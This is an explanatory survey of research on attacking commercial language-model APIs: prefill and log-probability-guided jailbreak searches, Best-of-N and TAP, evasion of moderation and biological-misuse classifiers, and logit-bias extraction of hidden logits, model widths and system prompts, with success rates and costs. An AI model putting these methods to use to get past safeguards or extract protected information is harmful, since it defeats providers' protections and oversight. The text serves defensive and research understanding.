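OpenAI's own API doesn't offer prefill. Do reached GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and records that Azure accepted a final assistant message "via proxy". The model may not have continued that message, because the software may add the marker that closes it and then open a new assistant message for the model to write. That would make the caller's text a forged turn, which the model would see as a finished earlier reply, and the model would be free to choose the first token of its new message.

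The one GPT-4o success that Do prints looks like a forged turn. The caller's text opened a JSON object and a text field named "response", so a true continuation would have started inside that field. GPT-4o instead began a new object with a field named "script", and joining the two pieces doesn't give valid JSON. A model can sometimes restart an object while continuing a prefill, so this one example doesn't prove that the turn was forged. The proxy could also have changed the request before it reached Azure.

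A harmless test could show whether a model is continuing the assistant message or starting a new one. The caller could end the message partway through a word, as in "The shop sells wool jum", and repeat the request several times. A model continuing the message should nearly always begin with the missing letters, while one starting a new message would normally begin with a whole word. Do's article contains no such test. It is also unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the message, because the printed example, an agreement followed by code, would look the same either way.

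This matters most for the GPT results. Do concludes that GPT-4o-mini's safety training usually overcame the prefill. But if Azure had closed the message, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o faced a prefill, and their results (0.5% and 1.4%) would not measure how well they resist one.

### Why success rates fell

API blocks fully explain the zero for Claude 4.6 Opus, but not the results for Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the attack reached those two models.

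Better training probably explains part of the fall for Claude. Qi and colleagues had shown that training a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer makes prefills much less effective, and by 2025 Claude models behaved as if they had been trained similarly. Anthropic's two system cards for the 4.5 models describe the behaviour but not its cause.

Newer models may also recognize that they didn't write the prefill. Do cites research in which some of them, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, could detect inserted text. But a model can detect a prefill and still continue it, or refuse because the content is harmful without noticing that it didn't write the text. Attack success rates therefore don't show whether a model recognized the tampering or has learned to refuse partway through a response, because the attack fails in both cases.

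Filters outside the model could also make an attack fail, by blocking a harmful answer that the model would have given. Because Do reports only totals for each model, failures caused by filters can't be separated from refusals. For Claude, Anthropic's descriptions of replies that turn into refusals partway through suggest that much of the resistance comes from the model itself. There is no comparable description for Gemini or GPT in these tests.

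The attackers' effort also changed, since Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted their attacks to particular models, while Do ran the same list of variants on all of them. A fixed list can miss the opening that works best on a given model. Do's list relied heavily on openings that agree to the request, and none of the variants the article names uses a fake citation. Struppek and colleagues tried fake citations on six open-weight models, and they succeeded on an average of 67.5% of requests.

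Struppek and colleagues showed that prefill attacks still work on recent open-weight models. Any real drop in the attacks' success rate on closed models would therefore have to come from something the developers of those models did in training, in filters or at the API.

To separate these causes, someone would need to run the same requests against an old and a new Claude model, with and without a prefill, using the same judge and number of tries, and record whether the model or a filter ended each answer. Anthropic's audit comes closest because it puts several models through the same scenarios, but it covers only recent models and doesn't compare Opus 4.5 with Claude 3 Opus, for which Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100%. The public API has blocked prefills since Claude 4.6, so only Anthropic, or a tester to whom it gives special access, can measure whether the newer models would resist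 a prefill without the block.

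## Using log-probabilities to search for jailbreaks

OpenAI's API doesn't let callers write the start of a model's answer, so an attacker can't prefill an agreement. But in December 2023, OpenAI began returning log-probabilities for the GPT models that Andriushchenko and colleagues later attacked. These show how likely a model was to open its answer with a particular word. An attacker can use them to keep changing a prompt until the model becomes likely to open with an agreement by itself.

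### What a probability adds to a refusal

Suppose an attacker tries two versions of a prompt and the model refuses both. The refusals look the same, but the first prompt may have had a 0.010% chance of getting a compliant opening and the second a 0.030% chance. With log-probabilities, the attacker can see this difference from one request per prompt. Without them, the attacker would have to send each prompt thousands of times, because even the better one gets a compliant opening only about once in 3,300 tries.

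Random search turns this into a method. The attacker adds some filler text to the request, changes a small piece of it at random, and reads the log-probability of a compliant first token. If the number rose, the change stays, and if it fell, the attacker goes back to the previous version. An invented run might go like this:

| Prompt | Log-probability of a compliant first token | Probability | Decision |
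|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −9.2 | 0.010% | |
| Change 1 | −9.6 | 0.007% | Discard |
| Change 2 | −8.1 | 0.030% | Keep |
| Change 3 | −8.4 | 0.022% | Discard |
| Change 4 | −6.0 | 0.25% | Keep |
| Change 5 | −6.3 | 0.18% | Discard |
| Change 6 | −3.2 | 4.1% | Keep |
| Change 7 | −0.9 | 40.7% | Keep |

Someone who sampled one answer per prompt and saw only the text would have about a 95% chance of getting only refusals through change 6. They would have no reason to keep changes 2 and 4, and the later changes might not have worked without them.

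The token has to be among the 20 most likely, because OpenAI's API lists log-probabilities only for those. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that careful wording of the prompt was usually enough to get it there.

A likely first token is also only a proxy for a harmful answer. When the same researchers used very long filler on an open-weight model, the model sometimes began with the target word but then answered an unrelated question. The proxy works as well as it does for the same reason a prefilled agreement works.

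### How much the gradients matter

The best-known search of this kind needs the weights. Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023. It looks for added text $x$ that makes a chosen opening $y$ as likely as possible after the request $r$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P_M(y_i \mid r, x, y_{<i})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the opening. At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would lower this loss. It draws a batch of candidates from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the best.

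*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the first half of each step uses gradients. The second half needs only the loss, which a caller can calculate from the probabilities the API returns. The random search above is a simplified version of this second half, with $L = 1$ and no shortlist.

Losing the gradients weakens the attack surprisingly little. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu et al., 2024) tested an improved GCG on Llama-2-7B with and without them. After 1,000 steps, it had produced the exact target opening for 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%. Hayase and colleagues found something similar on another open model, Vicuna 7B, where their gradient-free search did about 30% better than the original GCG. For this type of attack, then, gradients mostly reduce the number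 of queries needed.

Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that a standard GCG run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which takes up to 256,000 queries, would cost $18 per request even if the API supplied everything the attack needed.

### Random search on GPT models

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked three dated snapshots of GPT models. They put each of their 50 requests into a long hand-written template, added 25 tokens of filler, and let the search make up to 10,000 changes, with up to ten restarts. They also started many searches from filler that had already worked on an easier request, a method they call self-transfer.

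| Snapshot | Template alone | Template, random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 100% | Not needed |
| gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 28% | 96% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 0% with the standard template, 72% with a custom one | 100% with the custom one |

The template alone was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that result doesn't depend on log-probabilities. The best evidence that the search matters comes from GPT-4 Turbo, where it raised the same template's success rate by 68 percentage points. On GPT-4o, the search added 28 points to a custom template. That probably understates how much log-probabilities helped, because the researchers had also used them to refine the custom template by hand. With the standard template, the search barely helped on GPT-4o, so the method needs a reasonable starting point.

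The 10,000 changes are an upper limit, and many searches may have stopped well before reaching it. On Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, most requests needed fewer than 200 changes when the search started from filler that had worked before.

Noise in the log-probabilities also complicated the search. When GPT-4 Turbo was sent an identical prompt 1,000 times, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, the log-probabilities varied between replies. A change to the prompt can therefore look like an improvement when it isn't one. Hayase and colleagues measured similar noise in another OpenAI model and found a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst prompts in their search usually differed by at least 3. Noise that small hinders an attacker only slightly.

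Results for a fixed attack can be much lower. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an attack labelled "Adaptive", which is probably a version of this one. The attack's reported success rates at the maximum number of queries were 100% on GPT-3.5, 9% on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude Sonnet 4. The paper groups it with attacks that transfer from other models, so these figures may be weak evidence of how well a search works when it uses the target's own probabilities.

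### Using an open model to propose changes

Most random changes make a prompt worse, and the attacker pays to test each one on the closed model. PAL (Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs) tries to filter out the bad changes first, using an open model, Vicuna-7B. It uses Vicuna's gradients to generate 128 candidate changes and sends only the 32 that work best on Vicuna to the closed model. It then uses the closed model's probabilities to choose which one to keep. The attacker can also fine-tune Vicuna on the closed model's replies during the attack, so that the two models behave more alike.

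Sitawarin and colleagues tried PAL on 50 AdvBench requests, allowing 25,000 queries for each. Two of the researchers read the answers and counted as successes only those that would clearly help someone carry out the harmful request.

| Target | Version of PAL | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Without fine-tuning | 78% | $0.24 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | With fine-tuning | 84% | $0.40 |
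| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Without fine-tuning | 70% | $0.53 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | With fine-tuning | 74% | $0.88 |

Only 6 of the 37 successes on the newer snapshot with fine-tuning repeated the target opening word for word. Optimizing for the target opening evidently made other compliant openings more likely too.

Hayase and colleagues attempted the harder task of making a model output an exact harmful string of their choice. The attacker already knows the string, so the output gives them no new information. The attack matters more when a model's output triggers actions, such as a payment or a call to another program. They targeted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text, and used Mistral 7B as their open model.

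The attack succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings with a limit of 10 cents per string, and on 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. About 28% of the strings needed no search, because the starting prompt repeated the string and the model kept repeating it. When the search started from random text instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings.

Their most direct test of what the target's probabilities add used Vicuna 13B as the helper and Vicuna 7B as the target. Prompts optimised on the helper alone worked on the target for none of the strings. When the search could also score each candidate on the target, it succeeded for 38.8% of the strings.

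A safety filter can leak information in the same way. OpenAI's text-moderation-007, a free service for detecting harmful text, returned a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag. Hayase and colleagues used the sum of these scores to guide a search. After 2,000 requests, they had found a single 20-token suffix that kept 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings from being flagged. The filter missed about a third of the full set of strings even without a suffix, so the search accounts for most of the effect but not all of it.

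PAL and the exact-string attack relied on logit bias to read the probabilities of tokens that the API didn't list. OpenAI blocked that method in March 2024, which stopped the two attacks or at least made them much more expensive. Random search on the first token doesn't need logit bias, and the GPT-4o results above used a snapshot from two months after the change.

### Which of these models are gone

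None of the GPT snapshots in these three studies is still available through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and October 23, 2026 for gpt-4o-2024-05-13. It lists gpt-4-1106-preview twice, under March 26 and October 23, 2026. OpenAI shut down the moderation model on October 27, 2025, and had scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 for shutdown in September 2024. Two later GPT-4o snapshots were still running in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire them on January 14, 2027.

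### What hiding the probabilities achieves

According to Sitawarin and colleagues, removing log-probabilities and logit bias from the API would stop PAL, but it would also make the API much less useful and wouldn't stop attacks that work from text. In one such attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, a judge model scores the target's replies, and the attacker model develops the best versions further. A written reply often carries more information than a yes or no, since a model may refuse curtly, explain what is wrong with the request, or give a partial answer.

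Sitawarin and colleagues ran TAP on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 themselves, which allows a fair comparison with PAL.

| Attack | What it reads | Success rate | Average queries per success | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Text | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| PAL without fine-tuning | Probabilities | 70% | 3,700 | $0.53 |
| PAL with fine-tuning | Probabilities | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |

PAL succeeded more often than TAP and cost less, but it needed over a hundred times as many queries. Its queries are cheap because each one returns a single token. The GPT-4 judge accounted for $4.21 of the $5.34 cost of a full TAP run. With a free judge, TAP would have cost roughly $0.36 per success, less than either version of PAL. So using log-probabilities was cheaper partly because judges were expensive in early 2024.

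The difference between PAL and TAP was larger on Llama-2-7B, a more resistant model. The researchers treated it as if it sat behind OpenAI's API, and PAL succeeded on 48% of requests. TAP's published result on that model was 4%, counted slightly differently. This is consistent with the model's replies giving an attacker little guidance when nearly all of them are flat refusals. Hiding probabilities should therefore help most on models that are already hard to jailbreak and do little for easier ones.

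Withholding log-probabilities also helps less if another company's API still returns them, as Andriushchenko and colleagues showed by transferring prompts from GPT-4 to Claude. On Claude 3 Sonnet, with one try per request and everything in a single user message, their template succeeded on 2% of requests by itself and on 86% with the filler from GPT-4. The same transfer never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 tries. Keeping the probabilities private may well have helped for those two models, though prefill then gave the attackers another way to jailbreak them.

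### Best-of-N, which only needs text

An attacker can also try many times without using any feedback. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and altered each at random by shuffling letters, changing capitals and adding typos. They sent up to 10,000 versions of each request, without using earlier results to choose later versions, and stopped when one worked.

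With 10,000 tries, this succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single try with the unaltered request succeeded on 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini. A hundred tries were enough for 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9.

With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as requests repeated unaltered on the three models. But a successful prompt worked again only about 20% of the time, so Best-of-N mostly finds prompts that succeeded by luck. A random search that raises the probability of compliance to 90% finds a much more reliable prompt.

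On GPT-4o, random search succeeded on 100% of requests with up to 10,000 changes per run, and Best-of-N succeeded on 89% with up to 10,000 tries. These rates are only loosely comparable because the studies used different starting prompts and scoring rules. Andriushchenko and colleagues began with a template that already worked on 72% of their requests, and they required a perfect score from the judge. Hughes and colleagues began with plain requests and counted partial answers if they contained relevant information. Still, someone using Best-of-N could jailbreak the same family of models on most requests without access to probabilities and with much less skill.

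Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of tries $N$ roughly as

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. Fitting this to the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures above gives $b \approx 0.28$ and predicts about 88% at 100,000 tries. That prediction is shaky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which tested open-weight models, found that success doesn't follow a fixed power law and that the shape of the curve at high $N$ depends on the hardest requests in the test set. The tries also have to be different from one another, as *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out. Ten thousand copies of one prompt to a model that always gives the same answer amount to a single try.

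### Text-only attacks on 2026 models

Newer closed models resist these attacks much better, but not completely. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three Claude models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The attacks used only the text of the replies, and an uncensored open-weight model wrote the prompts. The test included 7,826 harmful requests, and an answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

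| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises such as ciphers | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

TAP ran for only three rounds here, with a few dozen prompts per request at most. About half of its successes on the two Fable models came in the first round. An attacker with the budget of the 2024 studies might do considerably better. The strict judging also lowers the rates. If three votes out of five had been enough, the combined rate for TAP and persuasion on Opus 4.8 would have been 8.7% instead of 5.8%.

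Fable 5 leads under TAP largely because it often returned nothing. Among the prompts it answered, TAP succeeded on 9.7%, compared with 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from a later round with a newer attacker model, so Franco treats the size of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 as uncertain.

These results show that hiding probabilities doesn't make a frontier model safe from automated attack. Nobody tested these models with an API that returned probabilities, so we don't know how much more vulnerable they would be.

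In the most extreme case so far, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the filters around a model. An automated search that learned only whether each query had been flagged got past the classifiers that guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. After months of development, the attack took 660,000 queries and $330 for Anthropic's classifier, and 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's. Getting past the models' own refusals still required a separate jailbreak, found by a person.

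At those prices, withholding scores is hardly a financial obstacle, but it forces the attacker to send a huge number of queries, many of which the filter flags. The companies had agreed not to ban the researchers' accounts, but the researchers expect that repeated flags would get an ordinary account closed. They recommend that companies look for patterns across many requests, since checking each one separately is unlikely to stop a search like this.

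## Logit bias and the recovery of hidden model outputs

Logit bias lets an attacker change next-token probabilities directly instead of only through the prompt. It has mattered more for extracting information than for jailbreaking, despite this direct control. Until March 2024, callers could combine it with log-probabilities to work out numbers that OpenAI's API didn't list, and researchers used those numbers to recover part of two models.

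### What the setting does

The caller sends a list of tokens with a number for each, and the provider's software adds each number to that token's logit before the softmax. If $b_i$ is the bias on token $i$ (zero for any token not on the list), the new probability is

$$p'_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

When only one token has a bias, the effect is easier to see in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the model picks the token divided by the probability that it doesn't. A bias of $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^b$:

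$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^b \, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A logit bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, a bias of 5 by about 148, and a bias of 10 by about 22,000. In one example from OpenAI's guide to the setting, a recipe site wants the word "microwave" to appear more often. A bias of 1 often had no effect, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often. Another example bans "pot" for a cook who doesn't own one, so that the recipe might suggest a saucepan instead. Carlini and colleagues also list research uses, such as forcing output to meet fixed constraints and imitating the effect of fine-tuning.

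OpenAI's caps on the number and size of biases were far too loose to prevent these attacks. The cap on size has little effect, since the maximum bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{43}$.

### Why bias alone is a crude way to jailbreak a model

In principle, an attacker could ban the tokens that refusals usually start with. In the earlier worked example, the chat model opened with a refusal 99% of the time and an agreement 1% of the time, and it gave a harmful answer 90% of the time after agreeing. If a ban removed every refusal opening, the model would always open with an agreement, as if the attacker had prefilled one. If the ban removed openings that accounted for only 98 of the 99 percentage points, refusals and agreements would be equally likely, and the rate of harmful answers would still rise from 0.9% to 45%.

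A real model can refuse in far more ways than this example allows. The ban applies to tokens, and a single word can have several. OpenAI's guide bans two tokens to block "time", because the word has a different token when a space comes before it. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* warns that a model that strongly favors a word will produce it with other tokens, and may spell it out letter by letter. A refusal can also start with a harmless word like "The" or "This", which an attacker can't ban without damaging the rest of the answer.

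Forcing an agreement has a different problem because the same bias applies at every position. Suppose the opening token of an agreement has a probability of 0.01%. A bias of 9.2 raises that to about 50%. But if the same token normally has a one-in-a-million chance at each later position, the bias raises that to about 1%, and the token will probably appear again somewhere in a 200-token answer. A bias of 100 would make the model repeat the token until the answer ended. The caller could request one token and then drop the bias, but continuing from that token would require prefill or a raw completion endpoint.

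Few documented jailbreaks use logit bias alone. This may partly reflect a lack of testing, since attackers had easier methods. PAL and the exact-string attack used logit bias only to read probabilities.

### Reading a probability that the API doesn't list

In early 2024, OpenAI's API listed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. A caller could get any other token onto that list by giving it a large enough bias. The API then reported the token's biased probability, and the caller could undo the bias because they knew its value.

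Call the original probability $p$ and the reported one $q$. The odds rule above gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^b \, \frac{p}{1-p} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{q}{e^b(1-q) + q}$$

Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, derives the same result in logarithms. Suppose a caller adds a bias of 10 to some token and the API reports a probability of 0.18. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, the original probability is

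$$p = \frac{0.18}{22{,}026 \times 0.82 + 0.18} \approx 0.00001$$

That is 1 in 100,000, and the caller has learned it from a single request.

A bias of 2 would probably be too small to put this token on the list, since its probability would still be below 0.01%. A bias of 100 would be too large, since the probability would be so close to 1 that the API would report exactly 1, and the formula would no longer work.

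Carlini and colleagues got around this by leaving the model's most likely token unbiased and comparing the others with it. In the toy model from the first section, blick has the highest logit, 5, and zan the lowest, 0. If the API lists only the top two tokens, zan is normally hidden. With a bias of 6 on zan, the API lists zan at −0.35 and blick at −1.35. Zan is now 1 above blick, and subtracting the bias of 6 puts it 5 below, which is the true difference between their logits.

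With five tokens on the list, each request could measure four tokens against the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens took 25,000 requests per prompt. In practice it could take more, because OpenAI's log-probabilities were noisy. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) suggest that the noise came from several copies of the model running on different hardware. They left a second token unbiased and used the gap between the two unbiased tokens to tell which copy had answered. With four copies, they estimate an average of 133,000 requests per prompt.

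### Why full outputs reveal a model's width

Just before it produces logits, a model has reduced everything it has computed about the next token to a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's hidden width, $h$. The final layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden vector $g$ into logits:

$$z = W g$$

A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. The original LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each model computes its 32,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

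Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of 2, and two prompts give the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4). Every other output must then be some multiple of the first list plus some multiple of the second. If a third prompt gives 11 and 8 for the first two tokens, the multiples must be 2 and 1, so the remaining logits must be 5 and 4.

The general rule concerns rank, the number of columns in a matrix that can't be built by adding up multiples of the others. If the columns of $Q$ are the logits for many different prompts, and the columns of $G$ are the matching hidden vectors, then

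$$Q = WG, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

A researcher can therefore keep collecting outputs until the rank stops rising, at which point it normally equals the model's width. Log-probabilities differ from logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability from all the others removes this constant, and the rank of the differences has the same limit.

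Rounding errors keep real outputs from fitting the pattern exactly, so Carlini and colleagues calculated singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values suddenly drop. They tested this on six open-weight models, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

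The same calculation recovers the final layer, $W$, only up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. Some of that uncertainty is unavoidable, because a model with a rotated final layer and matching changes to its earlier layers would produce exactly the same outputs.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five of its models. The estimates in the table are for layers that the researchers chose not to extract, to protect the weights.

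| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering the two complete layers cost $16 in total. The paper's summary puts the cost of finding GPT-3.5's width at under $200, which fits the instruct model but not the chat model. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

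Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, did publish an estimate of the model's width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. The first reason is weak, because babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 isn't a power of two. The true width may well be closer to the 4,600 to 4,650 they measured.

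They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models with a width of 4,096. That estimate depends on the same guess, and they noted that the total count could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

These attacks extract information about a model from answers that can be completely harmless, unlike jailbreaks, which change what a model writes. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer has about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. Knowing that layer isn't enough to compute the gradients that an attack like GCG needs, because they depend on every layer between the prompt and the output. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the next layer down and no immediate practical consequences of learning the final one. They thought learning it might improve other attacks, but didn't test that.

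### The case for keeping the leak

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak could be useful to providers. The set of outputs a model can produce depends on the exact values in its final layer, so it works as a signature. They tested this with Pythia-70m, a small open-weight model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. An output from one stage fitted the signature of that stage, but not those of the stages just before and after it.

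Customers could use signatures to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. If the outputs change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly first.

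However, they point out that knowing the width doesn't let a competitor copy the final layer or improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues focus much more on defences, but the two papers don't really disagree about how much harm the known attacks can do. It is still unclear whether someone will find a way to extend those attacks.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a simpler audit that needs only ordinary log-probabilities. It repeatedly requests one token of output and checks whether the average log-probabilities have shifted. This works even though log-probabilities vary a little between identical requests. The main limitation is that many endpoints don't return them. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 164 did.

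### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. By their account, Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic's API was exposed through prefill, but it had never offered logit bias, so it needed no fix for this attack.

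OpenAI kept both settings but changed how they interacted. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* found that a bias still affected which token the model picked, but no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API returned. The recovery formula needs the biased probability $q$, which the API no longer reported. Around the same time, OpenAI lengthened the list of returned log-probabilities from five tokens to 20.

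The change also broke ordinary programs. The same developer had been giving chosen tokens a bias of 100 so that the list would show only those tokens, which made it easy to compare a fixed set of answers.

Carlini and colleagues showed that tighter limits on the bias wouldn't have been enough, because an attack would work even if the API reported only the most likely token and its probability, and allowed no bias except −1. In the toy model, a bias of −1 on dorv raises blick's probability from 86.18% to 93.04%, because the probability dorv loses goes to the other tokens. The caller can calculate from that rise that dorv started at 11.66%.

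A slower method still works after the change, and it needs no log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so a caller can search for the smallest bias that makes the model pick a given token. Suppose the caller knows that the logit of zan is less than 7 below that of blick, and tries the middle of the remaining range each time. A bias of 3.5 on zan still gives blick, 5.25 gives zan, 4.38 and 4.81 give blick, and 5.03 gives zan. After five requests, the caller knows that the difference between the two logits is between 4.81 and 5.03.

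Carlini and colleagues also found faster versions of the attack that bias many tokens at once. Each reply then shows which token had the highest logit after the biases were added, which narrows the range of possible logits for several tokens.

| Method | Log-probabilities needed | Requests per logit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference token | Top five | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
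| Bias of −1 | Top one | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| Search on one token at a time | None | 10.0 | 7.2 bits |
| Best search on many tokens | None | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

By these figures, the best remaining search takes about 15 times as many requests as the method OpenAI blocked. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 370,000 requests per prompt instead of 25,000. The number probably can't fall much further, because a reply that names one of about 300 tokens carries only around 8 bits of information. Under simplifying assumptions, Carlini and colleagues calculate that their best search is within about one request per logit of the theoretical minimum.

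Someone who already has a model's signature can avoid most of this cost. They can measure a few thousand logits and calculate the rest, as in the example with four tokens. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could collect the signature and publish it for others to use. But collecting it the first time is now expensive, and it has to be collected again whenever the provider retrains the final layer.

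Removing logit bias would be a more complete fix, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. They opposed removing it because it has ordinary uses. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens that has no adjustable values, which would stop their attack and still let users exclude unwanted words.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many businesses that build products on a model keep their system prompt hidden from users. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed that next-token probabilities can reveal the prompt's text. They trained a second, much smaller model to reconstruct a prompt from the full list of probabilities for a single token. The training prompts came from a collection of 2.33 million instructions.

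On new prompts from the same collection, the method recovered 27% word for word from Llama-2 7B and 23% from its chat version. The researchers also tried 20 jailbreak prompts that asked the model to reveal its instructions. The best of these recovered 36.5% from the base model, more than their own method did, but none recovered any prompt exactly from the chat model. Training a model to keep its instructions secret changes what it writes, but the instructions still influence its probabilities, so an attacker who can read those doesn't need the model to write the instructions out.

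The probabilities carry this much information because earlier text continues to affect them slightly. Morris and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages, and the next-token probabilities still differed slightly well after the changed word. Much of the difference was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. The inversion method therefore performed poorly until it had nearly all the probabilities, so the 20 log-probabilities that OpenAI's API returns would be far too few. An attacker would first have to recover the others with logit bias.

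These demonstrations used an open-weight model and prompts of at most 64 tokens. When the prompts came from other sources, exact recovery from the chat model fell to 8% for coding tasks and 7% for a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The reconstructions were usually on topic but often got names wrong. In one, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* became one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. Such reconstructions may be good enough for an attacker who wants to know roughly what a hidden prompt contains.

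Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) later used the limit on rank to greatly improve prompt recovery. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, they show that a few thousand log-probabilities contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they put the number at about 4,600 instead of 100,277. This makes it practical to use the probabilities for many tokens of the answer, which helps because some parts of a prompt affect only later output. Their method recovered 51% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, up from 23%. For coding prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method.

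That earlier method used only the model's text, so hiding probabilities wouldn't fully protect a prompt. Nazir and colleagues got lower results on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, at 33% in their main test.

They describe OpenAI's API as still open to the slow search with logit bias. Recovering one prompt with the setup that gave their best results would take over a million requests, because it uses 64 tokens of output and each token requires reading 4,600 logits at 3.7 requests per logit.

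### Detecting a model's number format

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) used a single API reply, without logit bias, to work out which number format a model uses for its logits. These formats differ in precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16 and can therefore represent fewer values.

The log-probabilities in a reply are the logits minus one shared constant. Subtracting it shifts them all by the same amount away from the values the logits' number format can represent. The researchers searched for a constant that, when added back to all 20 log-probabilities, gave values that a given format can represent. If the model had used a more precise format, all 20 would be very unlikely to fit by chance. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

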